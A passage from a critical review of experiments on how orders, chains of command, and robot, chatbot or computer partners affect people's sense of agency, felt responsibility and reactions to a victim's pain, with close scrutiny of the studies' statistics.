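The effect on binding seems real, but the later figures are much smaller than the first. Perhaps orders have a stronger effect when the person giving them is in the room. An experimenter who knows the hypothesis may also influence participants unintentionally, which is one reason Akyüz and colleagues removed theirs. The studies also differ in how people entered their estimates, and home computers add noise, so the comparison is only suggestive.

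Orders reduce felt responsibility much more consistently than they reduce binding. In the scanner group, binding did not change, but average responsibility ratings fell from 855 to 316 on the researchers' scale. From the binding data alone, a reader would have concluded that orders made no difference to these participants.

### Preserved agency and military rank

The scanner study compared participants whose binding and responsibility ratings fell a lot under orders with those in whom they fell less. It did not find that most people's sense of agency and felt responsibility survive orders. The drops in binding and ratings were modestly correlated (0.38). Participants whose binding held up better under orders also showed relatively more activity in part of the medial frontal gyrus, near the midline of the brain. This part is also active when people resolve a conflict between two possible actions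 or stop themselves from carrying out a plan. Caspar and colleagues suggest that these participants were still trying to act autonomously while they obeyed. This is plausible, but it rests on correlations among 25 people, and the researchers inferred this effort from the brain activity instead of measuring it.

Soldiers obey orders as part of their job, but they also have a legal duty to refuse unlawful ones. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) ran the shock task first with 38 junior officer cadets and 39 civilian students, then with 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates.

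| Group | Longer time estimates under orders | Weaker brain response to the tone under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | Yes | Yes |
| Junior cadets, both studies | No | Yes |
| Senior cadets | Yes | No |
| Privates | No | No |

The effects on time estimates were moderate, about 0.6 standard deviations for the civilians and the senior cadets. For the junior cadets in the first study, a Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of an effect by about four to one. Caspar and colleagues attribute the missing effect to the free-choice block, where junior cadets gave relatively longer estimates than civilians. In the second study, privates gave relatively longer estimates in that block than senior cadets. The researchers conclude that life in a strict hierarchy may weaken the sense of agency even when people can choose, and that training officers to be accountable may restore it.

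That conclusion goes further than the data. The researchers expressed each estimate relative to the same person's average, because people use the scale differently. This removes any difference in overall level between the groups, so the estimates can't show that soldiers generally have a weaker sense of agency than civilians. The two measures also gave different results by rank. Orders changed the junior cadets' brain responses but not their time estimates, and the reverse was true of the senior cadets.

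In both studies, equal binding under free choice and orders also has two possible explanations. The person may have kept a strong sense of agency while obeying, or may have had a weak one in both conditions. Caspar and colleagues favour the first explanation for people in the scanner and the second for junior cadets. They acknowledge in the scanner study that absolute binding scores are hard to interpret.

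The military study compared different people at different career stages, so selection could explain the result if cadets with a weak sense of agency tend to leave. Caspar and colleagues checked this, but found that junior cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency, on these measures, than those who left. Showing that training changed the cadets would require following the same people for years.

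### Fewer options or more authority?

An order leaves a person only one approved action and puts someone's authority behind it. Either the restricted choice or the authority could lower the person's sense of agency.

Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, used the rotating clock and varied only whether participants had one, three or seven buttons to choose from. Binding was strongest with seven buttons and weakest with one, although nobody gave a harmful order and the outcome was always the same. Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, compared an instructed key press with free choices among two, three or four keys, and found that choice affected ratings of control as well as binding. Having fewer options is therefore enough to lower both. Caspar and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the same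 mechanism might explain their result.

Binding still occurs when people have only one option. *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency* points out that the volunteers in the original clock experiment of 2002 had only one key and still showed a strong effect. Having an action in mind and choosing when to perform it may be enough to produce binding. The agents in the 2016 experiments also chose when to press, which is another reason to doubt that they experienced obeying as a passive movement.

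It is less clear that authority has any effect beyond that of losing options. In the military study, it made no detectable difference whether an officer or a civilian gave the orders. In the 2018 study, orders from a fellow participant lengthened estimates about as much as an experimenter's orders had two years earlier. Authority may even have the opposite effect. *Influencing the Sense of Agency*, a doctoral thesis (Damen, 2015), reports that cues of authority increase the sense of agency.

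On the other hand, people in the scanner had lost the same choice as everyone else, but their binding did not change on average when no experimenter was in the room. That would make sense if the experimenter's presence mattered. But binding did fall in the Utrecht study, where no experimenter was present either. Participants in that study could not disobey, because only the key named in the order worked, whereas both buttons always worked in the scanner. The Utrecht study is therefore closer to a test of lost options than of obedience.

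On this evidence, the loss of options probably explains much of the drop in binding, but it is unclear how much authority contributes. A better test would leave people with the same single action in every condition, chosen by an experimenter in one and by a coin toss in another.

The responsibility ratings probably depend on more than the options a person had. Someone who has carried out an order knows that another person made the decision, and can give that as a reason for rating her own responsibility lower, however the key press felt. The lower rating may be an accurate judgement about who decided, an excuse, or some of each.

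The results also do little to settle the dispute between Milgram and his critics. They support his claim that people who obey feel less responsible. But the experiments barely test the critics' view that people obey as engaged followers of a cause, because the experimenter's orders to shock or not came in no meaningful pattern and served no purpose the agent could believe in.

### Weaker binding and harmful conduct

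Caspar and colleagues suggest that keeping a sense of agency might protect people against harmful obedience, and that losing it might help explain why so many comply. None of their experiments described here tests this. The experimenters fixed the amount of harm under orders in advance (30 shocks in 60 trials in the 2016 experiments), so agents whose binding fell could not do more harm than others unless they disobeyed. Hardly anyone disobeyed. In the scanner, agents went against the instruction in an average of 1.4 trials, and the researchers excluded one participant who did so throughout a block. They say they did not design the task to produce disobedience.

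Harm was also common without orders. In the first 2016 experiment, agents in the shock group freely gave about 31 shocks in 60 trials, almost exactly the number that the experimenter later ordered. Women who had first been victims gave more shocks if they had received more, so resentment or imitation may have contributed.

In that experiment, agents who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire showed a larger drop in binding when their actions caused harm. This suggests that weak binding isn't simply a sign of indifference to the victim. If weaker binding made people readier to hurt others, the most empathic participants would be the most likely to do so, which seems unlikely. They may have been distancing themselves from something that upset them.

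The Utrecht study gives a little evidence about what people do after following orders. Participants who began with free choice took money in 36% of their free trials, compared with 14% among those who had first spent a block under orders. This runs against the idea that obeying makes people more willing to harm. But the statistical test treated 2,516 trials as independent, although they came from only 42 people. Eleven of those people never took money and one always did, so a few unusual people in one group could account for much of the gap.

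Brigaglia (2026), in *Obedience and voluntary control*, describes responsible obedience as keeping some deliberate control over one's choice of action, mainly in order to examine what one has been told to do. Researchers could measure this behavior by giving participants an order they ought to refuse and testing whether those whose binding or felt responsibility had dropped the most were the least likely to refuse.

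### Orders from a machine

If people feel less agency under orders mainly because they lose options, it should matter little whether a person or a machine gives the instruction. Barlas tested this in 2019 with a humanoid robot. Participants pressed keys that they, another person or the robot had chosen. Binding and ratings of control were higher when participants chose freely than when they followed instructions, and were similar for instructions from the person and the robot.

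*Social influences on the sense of agency*, a master's thesis by Edwards (2025), found a different result with an on-screen chatbot. One study measured binding and another asked participants to rate their control. Both measures were highest when participants chose freely, lower when a person instructed them and lowest when the chatbot did. An instruction removes the choice of action whoever gives it, so the source must also have mattered. Perhaps people feel that they are cooperating with a human instructor but not with a chatbot. A robot with a body may also seem more like a person than text on a screen does, which could explain why the two results differ, but no experiment has yet compared robot and chatbot instructors directly.

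Neither study shows whether people would harm someone because a machine told them to. In Poland, Grzyb and colleagues (2023) ran a shortened version of Milgram's experiment with 40 participants, in which either a person or a humanoid robot played the experimenter. About 90% went to the end in both conditions. The experiment had too few participants and too little disobedience to detect a modest difference between the robot and the human, but it does show that people will follow harmful instructions from a robot, at least in a laboratory.

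It is less clear whose authority they were accepting. Participants knew that researchers had invited them and set up the robot, so they may have displaced responsibility to the university rather than the machine. An employee who follows instructions from her company's software is in a similar position, because the software has the authority of the managers who installed it. She can be penalized for refusing an instruction, unlike advice, which she may decline.

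## Giving and relaying orders to a person, a robot or a computer

In Milgram's experiments, more people obeyed to the end when somebody else pressed the switch. The 65% obedience rate that Milgram reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) came from people who operated the shock machine themselves. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, went back to his records and describe a later variation, in which the participant only read out the word pairs for the memory test. An accomplice posing as another volunteer gave the shocks. Of 40 participants, 37 (92.5%) continued to the end. (Nick Haslam, who led this analysis, is not the Alex Haslam who proposed engaged followership.)

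Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and tested 14 features of the set-up at once. Having someone else give the shocks multiplied the odds of obeying by about nine, though the plausible range is 2.5 to 34. Only one version had this feature, so the analysis can't separate its effect from that of anything else unusual about that version, such as the presence of a companion who obeyed throughout. In another version, participants gave the shocks themselves while accomplices urged them to continue, and 29 of 40 (72.5%) went to the end. An obedient companion therefore probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

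The experimenter gave the orders, the accomplice carried them out, and the participant helped by reading out the word pairs. In 1974 Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann came closer to a real chain of command by comparing "transmitters", who only passed on the order to shock, with "executants", who carried it out. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) summarises this work as showing that intermediaries were more likely to obey harmful orders than the people who carried them out.

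People in these roles may obey more because they feel less responsible, or because the job is less unpleasant. Milgram's results show that unpleasantness matters. When participants gave the shocks themselves, 65% obeyed if the learner was in another room and did not cry out, 40% if he sat in the same room, and 30% if they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. Their part in the decision was the same in all three cases. To find out whether being one step removed also changes how people experience their actions, researchers have to measure that experience.

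### Does agency pass to the person in charge?

If people who obey orders lose some of their sense of agency, the person giving the orders might gain it. Caspar and colleagues (2018) called this the "socially optimistic" hypothesis, because somebody in the chain would still experience the outcome as their own doing. On the "socially pessimistic" hypothesis, neither person does, because the commander doesn't perform the action and the person obeying doesn't choose it.

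Pfister, Obhi and colleagues had already tested a very simple chain in *Action and perception in social contexts* (2014). Two people sat side by side, each with a key. The leader pressed her key whenever she liked, and a tone followed 100 to 600 milliseconds later. The follower pressed the other key as fast as possible after hearing the tone. In a second experiment, the follower's press produced another tone after a similar delay. At the end of each trial, one of the two estimated the length of one interval.

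Pfister and colleagues had no condition in which people only listened, so they compared the leader's and follower's estimates of the same interval. Across both experiments, with 28 and 24 participants, leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the interval between the leader's press and the first tone, and for the interval between that tone and the follower's press. Leaders and followers did not differ reliably on the last interval, between the follower's press and the second tone. Pfister and colleagues concluded that leaders have some sense of agency over what the follower does, but found no sign that it extended to what the follower's action produced.

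The evidence for this boundary is weak. The gap between leaders and followers did not vary significantly across intervals (*p* = 0.094), so the data don't establish that binding stopped at the follower's action. In the first experiment, people underestimated every interval except when followers judged their own reaction time. Leaders might therefore have given shorter estimates of that interval because people judge their own reaction times differently, rather than because leaders felt a sense of agency. Pfister and colleagues also point out that the second tone came late, after several other events, which could weaken binding regardless of who caused the tone.

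Leaders in that experiment could press only one key, and nothing was at stake. Caspar and colleagues gave commanders a choice with real consequences. In their first experiment, the data came from 35 women, who worked in groups of three and took turns as commander, agent and victim. On each trial, the commander stood beside the agent and told her whether to give the victim a painful shock. The commander and agent each earned 5 cents per shock. In a comparison block, the agent decided and the commander only watched. The commander and agent both estimated the delay between the agent's key press and the tone that followed it.

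Commanders showed no more binding when they gave orders than when they watched. They estimated the delay at 477 milliseconds when giving orders and 475 when watching, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about four to one. When the same women chose and pressed the key themselves, they estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds.

The commanders still said they felt responsible, rating their responsibility at 81.5% on average. This was not reliably different from the 89% they reported when they had both chosen and acted.

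In this experiment, commanders spoke while agents pressed a key, so the lack of a movement could explain the commanders' longer estimates. In a second experiment, with data from 31 women, commanders also pressed a key, which put an instruction on the agent's screen. They wore headphones so that they could not hear the agent's press, and they estimated the delay between their own press and the tone. Caspar and colleagues varied how much control the commander had:

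| What happened to the commander's choice | Commander's average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| The agent had to carry it out | 90% |
| The computer replaced it with a random instruction, which the agent had to carry out | 64% |
| The agent saw it but could ignore it | 42% |

The commanders' errors in judging the delay did not differ reliably between these conditions. This test was noisier than the first because the delay included the agent's reaction time, which varied from trial to trial. But the women clearly understood how much control they had, since their ratings fell when they had less.

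Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders say they feel responsible because they know they ought to, and that time estimates are harder to bias in this way. That may be part of the explanation, but a wish to look good doesn't easily explain why the ratings fell by 26 points when the computer scrambled the instructions. The ratings could equally be sound judgements about who determined the outcome. Binding may be too closely tied to a person's own movement and its immediate effect to reflect a decision that someone else carries out.

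Neither measure explains how many shocks people gave. In the first experiment, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave when free to choose and act for themselves (31.6 against 29.2 in 60 trials). In the second, the difference reversed (31.3 against 36.3). Commanders ordered almost the same number both times, but free agents gave more in the second experiment. Caspar and colleagues suggested after the fact that free agents gave more because the victim could no longer tell whether the agent or the commander had decided to give a shock. If this is right, the number of shocks depended less on a person's place in the chain than on whether the victim could tell who had made the decision.

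### Commanding a human, commanding a robot and relaying an order

In 2022, Caspar and colleagues added a robot and an intermediary to this design. They expected intermediaries to have a weaker sense of agency than commanders. They also thought commanding a robot might strengthen the sense of agency, because a machine without intentions can't share responsibility.

The participant saw two live videos, one of the victim's hand and one of the agent's button box. She pressed "shock" or "no shock", the matching button on the box lit up, and the agent pressed it. If the order was to shock, the victim received a real, mildly painful shock and the participant earned 5 cents. In two of the three conditions, a voice told her "you can decide". She commanded a human accomplice of the experimenter in one and a robot in the other. The robot was a mechanical device for pressing buttons and did not look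 like a person. In the third condition, the experimenter told her on each trial whether to order a shock, and she relayed the order to the human. Each condition had 60 trials.

Forty people did the task in a brain scanner in Study 1, and 48 others did it with electrodes on the scalp in Study 2.

| | Commanding a human | Commanding a robot | Relaying an order to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks ordered, Study 1 | 24.34 | 24.13 | 24.63 |
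| Shocks ordered, Study 2 | 22.46 | 22.56 | 27.54 |
| Felt responsibility, Study 1 | 81% | 82% | 56% |
| Felt responsibility, Study 2 | 76% | 86% | 56% |

In both studies, commanders gave the victim almost the same number of shocks through a robot as through a human. Individual commanders ranged from never ordering a shock to ordering one on nearly every trial.

Relayers in Study 2 passed on about five more shocks than they ordered when they were free to choose, a statistically significant difference. The experimenter had told them to relay exactly 30 shocks, so their average of 27.54 reflects near-complete obedience and isn't evidence that being an intermediary makes people more willing to harm. An obedient participant relayed 30 shocks whether she would have chosen 5 or 55. If the experimenter had asked for 15, obedient relayers would have passed on fewer shocks than they ordered as commanders.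 The result does show that many people passed on shocks they would not have ordered themselves.

In Study 1, 12 of the 40 participants said they had deliberately disobeyed some orders, as did 13 of the 48 in Study 2. Ten people in each study disobeyed by refusing to pass on orders to shock. Relayers in Study 1 passed on fewer than 25 of the 30 shocks on average. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the scanner and headphones may have made the experimenter seem more distant, although she was in the room.

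In both studies, relaying an order lowered felt responsibility by 20 to 30 points compared with commanding. Relayers still rated their responsibility at about 56%, well above the 35% to 41% reported in earlier experiments by people who carried out orders themselves. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments involved different people and relayers had an easy way to refuse, but it does not support the idea that the person in the middle of a chain feels least responsible.

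The effect of the robot was less consistent. In Study 2, commanders felt about 11 points more responsible when a robot carried out their orders than when a human did, a moderate difference of about half a standard deviation. In Study 1, the difference was one point and the Bayesian analysis was inconclusive. The Study 2 result fits the idea that people can share responsibility with a human executant but not with a simple machine. But the commanders who felt more responsible with the robot did not order fewer shocks.

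Only participants in Study 2 estimated time intervals, because the delays in a scanner are too long. Binding did not differ between commanding a human, commanding a robot and relaying an order, and the Bayesian analysis favoured this result by nearly 28 to one. This is strong evidence that the three conditions were alike on this measure. However, nobody in the experiment shocked the victim directly, so the result does not show whether binding was strong or weak in all three. Also, only 28 of the 48 participants had usable data. Caspar and colleagues excluded seven because their estimates did not track the real delays, and 14 because they almost never or almost always gave shocks in at least one condition (one person met both criteria). The analysis therefore largely left out people with firm views about hurting others.

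Study 2 also offers some evidence, missing from the coercion experiments, that people with a stronger sense of agency and responsibility do less harm. Participants who felt more responsible as commanders ordered fewer shocks (a correlation of −0.39). So did those with stronger binding as commanders (longer interval estimates, which indicate weaker binding, correlated with more shocks at 0.44). Caspar and colleagues take this as a sign that agency and responsibility restrain people, but the causation could also be reversed. Participants rated their responsibility after each block, so somebody who had just ordered 50 shocks had a motive to play down her part.

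As in the military study, the researchers expressed each estimate relative to the same person's average, so a low score means only that someone's binding was stronger when she commanded than when she relayed. The correlation with binding therefore suggests that the people who ordered the fewest shocks were those whose binding strengthened most when they were free to decide.

### Reactions to the victim's pain

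Commanders might also be more willing to cause harm because the victim's pain affects them less. Study 2 measured the P3, a brain response that here peaked 340 to 440 milliseconds after the shock. The difference in P3 between trials with and without a shock was used to measure how strongly each person reacted to the victim's pain. It averaged 8.5 microvolts when people commanded a robot, 5.1 when they commanded a human and 5.4 when they relayed an order to a human. The gap between commanding a robot and commanding a human was moderate in size, and the Bayesian evidence for it was modest, at about four to one.

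A shock also made the victim's hand twitch, so the P3 might have reflected the movement instead of the pain. In Study 3, with usable recordings from 20 people, Caspar and colleagues gave the victim a shock on every trial, either painful or strong enough to move the fingers without hurting. The P3 was still larger for painful shocks. The executant was always a robot. The response to pain was about twice as large when participants made the decision as when they relayed it (4.2 versus 2.0 microvolts).

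Caspar and colleagues think that people process the consequences of their orders more fully when they can't displace responsibility onto another human. Commanders and relayers reacted about equally when a human carried out the order, but differently when a robot did. This pattern comes from comparing separate studies, though, because no group of participants both commanded and relayed orders to both a human and a robot. The explanation also fits the ratings only partly. In Study 2, people felt 20 points more responsible when they commanded a human than when they relayed an order to one, yet their P3 was the same. Participants may simply have paid more attention when a machine pressed the buttons. Their ratings of how painful the shocks were did not differ between conditions.

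The scans from Study 1 showed no significant differences between the three conditions. Only 23 people had usable scans, and at the strict threshold that brain imaging requires, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.9 standard deviations. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that none of the condition effects in their electrode recordings was that large. The null result therefore rules out very large differences but not the kind found in Study 2. The scan results also exclude 12 people who had ordered fewer than five shocks in each condition, who may have been the most sensitive to the victim's pain.

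To find out whether all three roles dull the reaction to pain, Caspar and colleagues compared these scans with those from their earlier experiment, in which other participants pressed the shock button themselves. Several areas linked to empathy and to watching other people's movements responded more strongly in people who had freely chosen and given the shocks than in commanders of a human or in relayers. People who had acted freely also showed more of a whole-brain activity pattern that scales with seeing a body part in pain than relayers did (by about 0.7 standard deviations), but they did not differ reliably from commanders of either a human or a robot.

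The abstract of the 2022 paper overstates the evidence when it describes the response in empathy-related areas as equally low for commanders and intermediaries. The only reliable difference in the pain pattern came from one of six comparisons with the earlier study, and its *p*-value of 0.015 would not survive a standard correction for six comparisons. The two groups were also different people in separate experiments, so they could have differed in more than their role. There is some evidence of a weaker reaction among people who relay an order, and less evidence of one among people who give an order.

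### Instructing a computer

Ordering a robot to press a shock button is unusual, but people give instructions to computers all day and rarely see any harm that results. Didion and colleagues adapted the leader and follower task to this more common situation in two online studies, with a computer as the follower.

In the first study, 36 people pressed a key, which produced a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved in that direction. For specific instructions, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice named the same direction. For general instructions, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

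Participants underestimated the interval between their key press and the beep, judged the interval between the beep and the voice about correctly, and overestimated the interval between the voice and the movement. Whether their instruction was specific made no difference. So this study found binding to the beep but not to the computer's action.

Didion and colleagues suspected that the beep had interfered and that participants didn't care where a square went. In the second study, 50 people moved a ghost left or right to collect points, and the voice responded directly to their key press. This time binding did extend to the computer's action. On the researchers' adjusted scale, people underestimated the interval between key press and voice by 42 milliseconds. They overestimated the interval between the voice and the ghost's movement by an average of 31 milliseconds, which was not reliably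 different from zero. As before, a specific instruction produced no more binding than a general one.

Participants also rated, from 0 to 4, how far they had caused the ghost to move, and these ratings did depend on the instruction. People mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it when they had pressed the space bar, whether they won or lost points. Didion and colleagues conclude that people who instruct a computer feel agency over its first action but not over the final outcome. They also conclude that people still judge that they caused the outcome when it is meaningful and their instruction is specific.

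The part about specific instructions is well supported, but the part about meaning isn't. The researchers asked for this rating only in the game with points, so they never used it to compare a meaningful outcome with a meaningless one.

The claim about feelings has a more serious problem. People underestimate long intervals more than short ones, so Didion and colleagues used a regression to remove the effect of length and then tested the remaining errors against zero. Those remaining errors average about zero across the data, however accurate people are. If participants judge one interval as relatively short, the other will tend to seem relatively long. A score of zero therefore means "about average for this experiment", not "no binding". Didion and colleagues report that the unadjusted errors gave a similar pattern, which supports a difference between the two intervals. But to show that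 binding was present for one and absent for the other, they would have needed a control condition in which people only watched and listened.

The two intervals also involved different kinds of events. The first ran from the participant's own movement to a sound, and the second from a spoken word to something on the screen. This difference could affect time estimates without any change in the sense of agency. Because the second interval began with the computer's action, estimates of it could only show whether people experienced that action as if it were their own. Unlike the commanders in the 2018 study, participants did not estimate the full interval from their instruction to its final outcome.

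The judgements are easier to interpret, and they agree with what those commanders reported. A participant who presses the space bar sets the ghost in motion every time, but she gives herself little credit for the movement because she had no say in its direction. Commanders likewise felt less responsible when a computer scrambled their choice, although each key press still led to an instruction. In both experiments, people claimed an outcome as their own to the extent that their instruction determined it.

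Didion and colleagues recommend that designers add pauses that make users reflect before instructing a computer, since an immediate feeling of agency may not extend to the result. They did not test whether such pauses change what people feel or do. Their participants had little to be responsible for, because the computer always followed their instructions and the worst outcome was a loss of ten points.

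## Sharing a task with a robot or a virtual partner

A person using a system that can act unprompted has a reason to wait, whereas a computer that only follows instructions leaves every decision to its user. A driver whose car can brake by itself may brake a little later when the traffic ahead slows. Silver and colleagues use the term "interfered agency" for situations in which another independent agent could act but is not really cooperating with the person. They propose that cooperation strengthens the person's sense of agency and that the presence of another agent without cooperation weakens it.

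Each student in the seizure experiment faced such a situation only once. Later researchers turned the bystander's problem into a game that one person can play dozens of times.

### A balloon that either player can stop

In *Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2016), two strangers sat in adjoining rooms and tried to stop a ball before it rolled off the end of a slope. Each believed they were playing with the other, but a program controlled the other player's moves. *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018) replaced the ball with a balloon and had one player of each pair do the task in a brain scanner.

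The balloon grew towards a pin at a speed that changed unpredictably. A participant who stopped it lost between 1 and 30 points, and generally lost fewer the longer she had waited. If it burst, she lost 80 to 99 points. On half the trials she saw only her own avatar and had to deal with the balloon alone. On the others she also saw the second player's avatar, and if that player stopped the balloon, she lost nothing. As in the volunteer's dilemma, a player lost points by acting but lost more if nobody acted. At the end of each trial she rated, from 1 to 8, how much control she had felt over the number of points lost.

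When two people could have caused something, a low agency rating may only mean that the participant isn't sure who did. Beyer and colleagues removed that doubt by stopping the balloon as soon as the participant pressed the button and showing a red frame around her avatar. They analysed only the trials on which she acted and the other player did not. Her press had the same consequences for her and for the balloon as when she was alone, and the only difference was that someone else might have pressed first.

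Participants still reported less control when the other player could have acted. Among the 20 people in the scanner analysis, ratings were 0.54 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.95). Among 19 others who played outside the scanner, the average drop was 0.26, which was not reliably different from the scanner group's. Bigger losses also lowered ratings, but the presence of another player made about the same difference after small and large losses.

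This effect is small compared with that of orders, which lowered felt responsibility by around 50 points out of 100. Beyer and colleagues also asked a different question, about control rather than responsibility.

In the 2016 experiment, Beyer and colleagues also recorded the feedback-related negativity, a brain response that follows news of an outcome. It was smaller when the other player could have acted, which they interpret as less attention to the outcome. Participants can't easily adjust this response to make themselves look better, so it is useful evidence that their ratings reflect more than politeness or excuses. The scanner study only partly supported this. Visual areas responded more strongly to the outcome when people had played alone, but the researchers did not find the predicted difference in the prefrontal cortex.

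### Harder decisions or shifted blame

Beyer and colleagues attribute the drop in ratings to what happens before the participant presses the button. A participant who plays alone only has to decide when to stop the balloon. With a second player, she also has to guess whether he will act and how much risk he will take, and decide whether to let him stop it. Thinking about this during the task makes her choice feel less fluent, and she later reports less control over the result.

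There is independent evidence that a difficult choice can reduce people's sense of control. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions* (Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Sidarus and Haggard in which people pressed one key when the target letter was S and another when it was H. Each press produced a colour on the screen. People responded faster and felt more control over the colour when the letters on either side matched the target than when they called for the other key. Participants did the task alone, so the conflict between the two responses was enough to lower their ratings of control.

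A rival explanation is that people shift blame after the event. If so, the second player's effect should be largest after a heavy loss, when there is the most blame to shift, but the size of the loss did not change the effect. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (2022) gives similar evidence from direct ratings of responsibility. Its 40 participants took more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones. The researchers had expected this gap to widen when people decided with others, but it was about the same when they decided privately (0.28), in a pair (0.25) or in a group (0.29).

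These results are evidence against the idea that people shift more blame when they lose more. They don't rule out that people claim slightly less control whenever someone else is involved, regardless of how the trial ends. A sample of 20 may also have been too small to detect a modest relationship between the size of the loss and the drop in ratings.

The brain data don't establish the decision-difficulty account either. The precuneus, a region that is often active when people think about other minds, was more active before the press when the other player could act. Participants also reported less control on trials where it was more active, though this link was not significant after correction for the four regions tested (*p* = 0.068). For the account to hold, the increase in precuneus activity must explain the drop in control ratings, but Beyer and colleagues found that it did not mediate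 the other player's effect. Participants who said they often take others' perspectives were no more affected by the other player than the rest.

Response times can't test this account well. A difficult choice normally slows people down and, on this account, should also lower their ratings of control. But in this game waiting reduced the loss, and a smaller loss raised the ratings, so slower presses went with higher ratings.

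The participants' lower ratings may also have been accurate. If a participant who is alone doesn't press, the balloon is certain to burst. With another player, she sometimes loses no points even if she does nothing, so on average her press makes less difference to how many points she loses. Her lower rating could reflect that, without any hesitation or excuse. To test this, researchers need something that can save the participant from having to act but has no intentions for her to guess.

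### A robot and a faulty air pump

In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) first had people play the balloon game with Cozmo, a small robot that sat across the table, and later used an old air pump. The participant and the robot each had a cube to tap. Before the solo blocks, Cozmo moved away from its cube and went into sleep mode. In the joint blocks, it could stop the balloon on 60% of trials, but only if the participant had let the inflation run 90% of its course. The researchers did not suggest that a person was controlling the robot.

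In the second experiment, a new pump always inflated the balloon until it burst, whereas an old one sometimes broke down first. A breakdown saved the participant from losing any points. The researchers programmed breakdowns to happen as often, and as late, as Cozmo's taps. In the third experiment, people played with Cozmo on one day and with a human accomplice on another. They could see the accomplice's hand but not the face.

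| What else could stop the balloon | People analysed | Control rating when nothing else could | Control rating when it could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 | 6.50 | 6.23 |
| Faulty pump | 30 | 5.82 | 5.72 |
| Robot or human | 26 | 6.58 | 6.28 |

As before, these ratings come from trials on which the participant stopped the balloon. Ratings dropped reliably with the robot but not with the pump, and the drop was similar for the robot and the human. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people feel less control because they treat the robot as an agent with intentions and have to consider what it might do. If participants had only been judging accurately that their press mattered less, their ratings should have dropped with the pump as well.

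Ciardo and colleagues did not test whether the robot's effect was larger than the pump's, which weakens the comparison. In their statistical models, the drop was 0.29 points for the robot and 0.09 for the pump. The published figures imply that the difference of 0.20 has a standard error of at least 0.12, so it would not be statistically significant.

The robot and the pump differed in more than apparent intention. Cozmo had its own points and a place in a ranking of the best players, and it lost no points when the participant lost some by stopping the balloon. The pump had no score, so the robot's presence may have mattered partly because it was a rival. Ratings were also lower overall in the pump experiment, and Ciardo and colleagues suspect that one faulty pump made the whole set-up seem unreliable.

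Ciardo and colleagues did not measure whether participants attributed intentions to Cozmo. A questionnaire asked how animate, humanlike, likeable, intelligent and safe the robot seemed, but none of these scores predicted how much control people felt when they played with it. Participants rated their control after seeing how many points they had lost. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments therefore can't show whether the robot changed the experience of acting or the way people judged it afterwards.

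Ciardo and colleagues warn that robots in homes and hospitals may make people less likely to act in an emergency, and they recommend that robots be able to detect emergencies and respond. Their results give little support to the warning. In the first experiment, the balloon burst on 14.3% of trials with Cozmo and 20.8% without it, so the pair did better than the person alone. When people stopped the balloon, it was about the same size whether or not Cozmo could act. This comparison doesn't fully test whether people held back, because Cozmo had already stopped the balloon on many of the trials where they waited longest.

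### Bobby, a partner on the screen

Beyer, Ciardo and their colleagues used only ratings. Le and colleagues added a measure of temporal binding and replaced the robot with "Bobby", a smiling emoji on a web page. Participants pressed the space bar to stop a growing circle before it turned red. Each press immediately produced a tone, and the circle turned green 600 to 1,000 milliseconds later. Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought that interval had lasted, and rated their control over the outcome.

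Bobby was a program set to act on 30% of the shared trials, and only once the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size. Distinct tones and colours showed who had stopped the circle, and a message then confirmed it. In a baseline condition, the circle stopped by itself while the participant watched. Le and colleagues recruited 142 people for the first experiment and analysed data from 123. For the second, they recruited 110 and analysed data from 102. They also lengthened the intervals to between 750 and 1,250 milliseconds and added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

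The binding score is the reproduced interval divided by the real one, so a lower score means stronger binding:

| Condition | Control, first experiment | Binding score, first experiment | Control, second experiment | Binding score, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69 | 0.98 | 72 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watching | – | – | 70 | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63 | 0.91 | 62 | 0.84 |

When a partner could also act, people reported less control, by 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. Binding, however, increased by 0.24 and 0.28 standard deviations. At the average delay in each experiment, the interval people reproduced was about 50 milliseconds shorter with Bobby than without him. By the usual interpretation, the partner reduced people's explicit sense of agency and increased their implicit one.

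The evidence that control ratings fell is much stronger than the evidence that binding rose. Combining both experiments, Le and colleagues report a Bayes factor above 1,000 for a difference in control ratings, but only 3 for a difference in binding. They also ran a joint analysis to confirm that Bobby affected the two measures differently, but it compared ratings out of 100 with proportions close to 1 without putting them on a common scale. The result would have been significant even if binding had not changed, so only the separate comparisons support the claim that binding rose.

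Ratings fell when Bobby could act but hardly changed when he only watched. The difference between these two conditions was clear (0.43 standard deviations), so an audience doesn't explain the drop. Le and colleagues make the same claim about binding, but the evidence for it is incomplete, because binding when Bobby watched did not differ reliably from binding when participants worked alone or when Bobby could act. The published statistics for this last comparison are also inconsistent. With 102 people, the reported test value of 1.15 implies an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations, not the 0.20 in the paper.

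People pressed less often when Bobby could also act than when they worked alone (68% of trials against 82% in the first experiment, and 66% against 83% in the second). On some trials Bobby stopped the circle before they could, so the lower rates don't show that they left the work to him.

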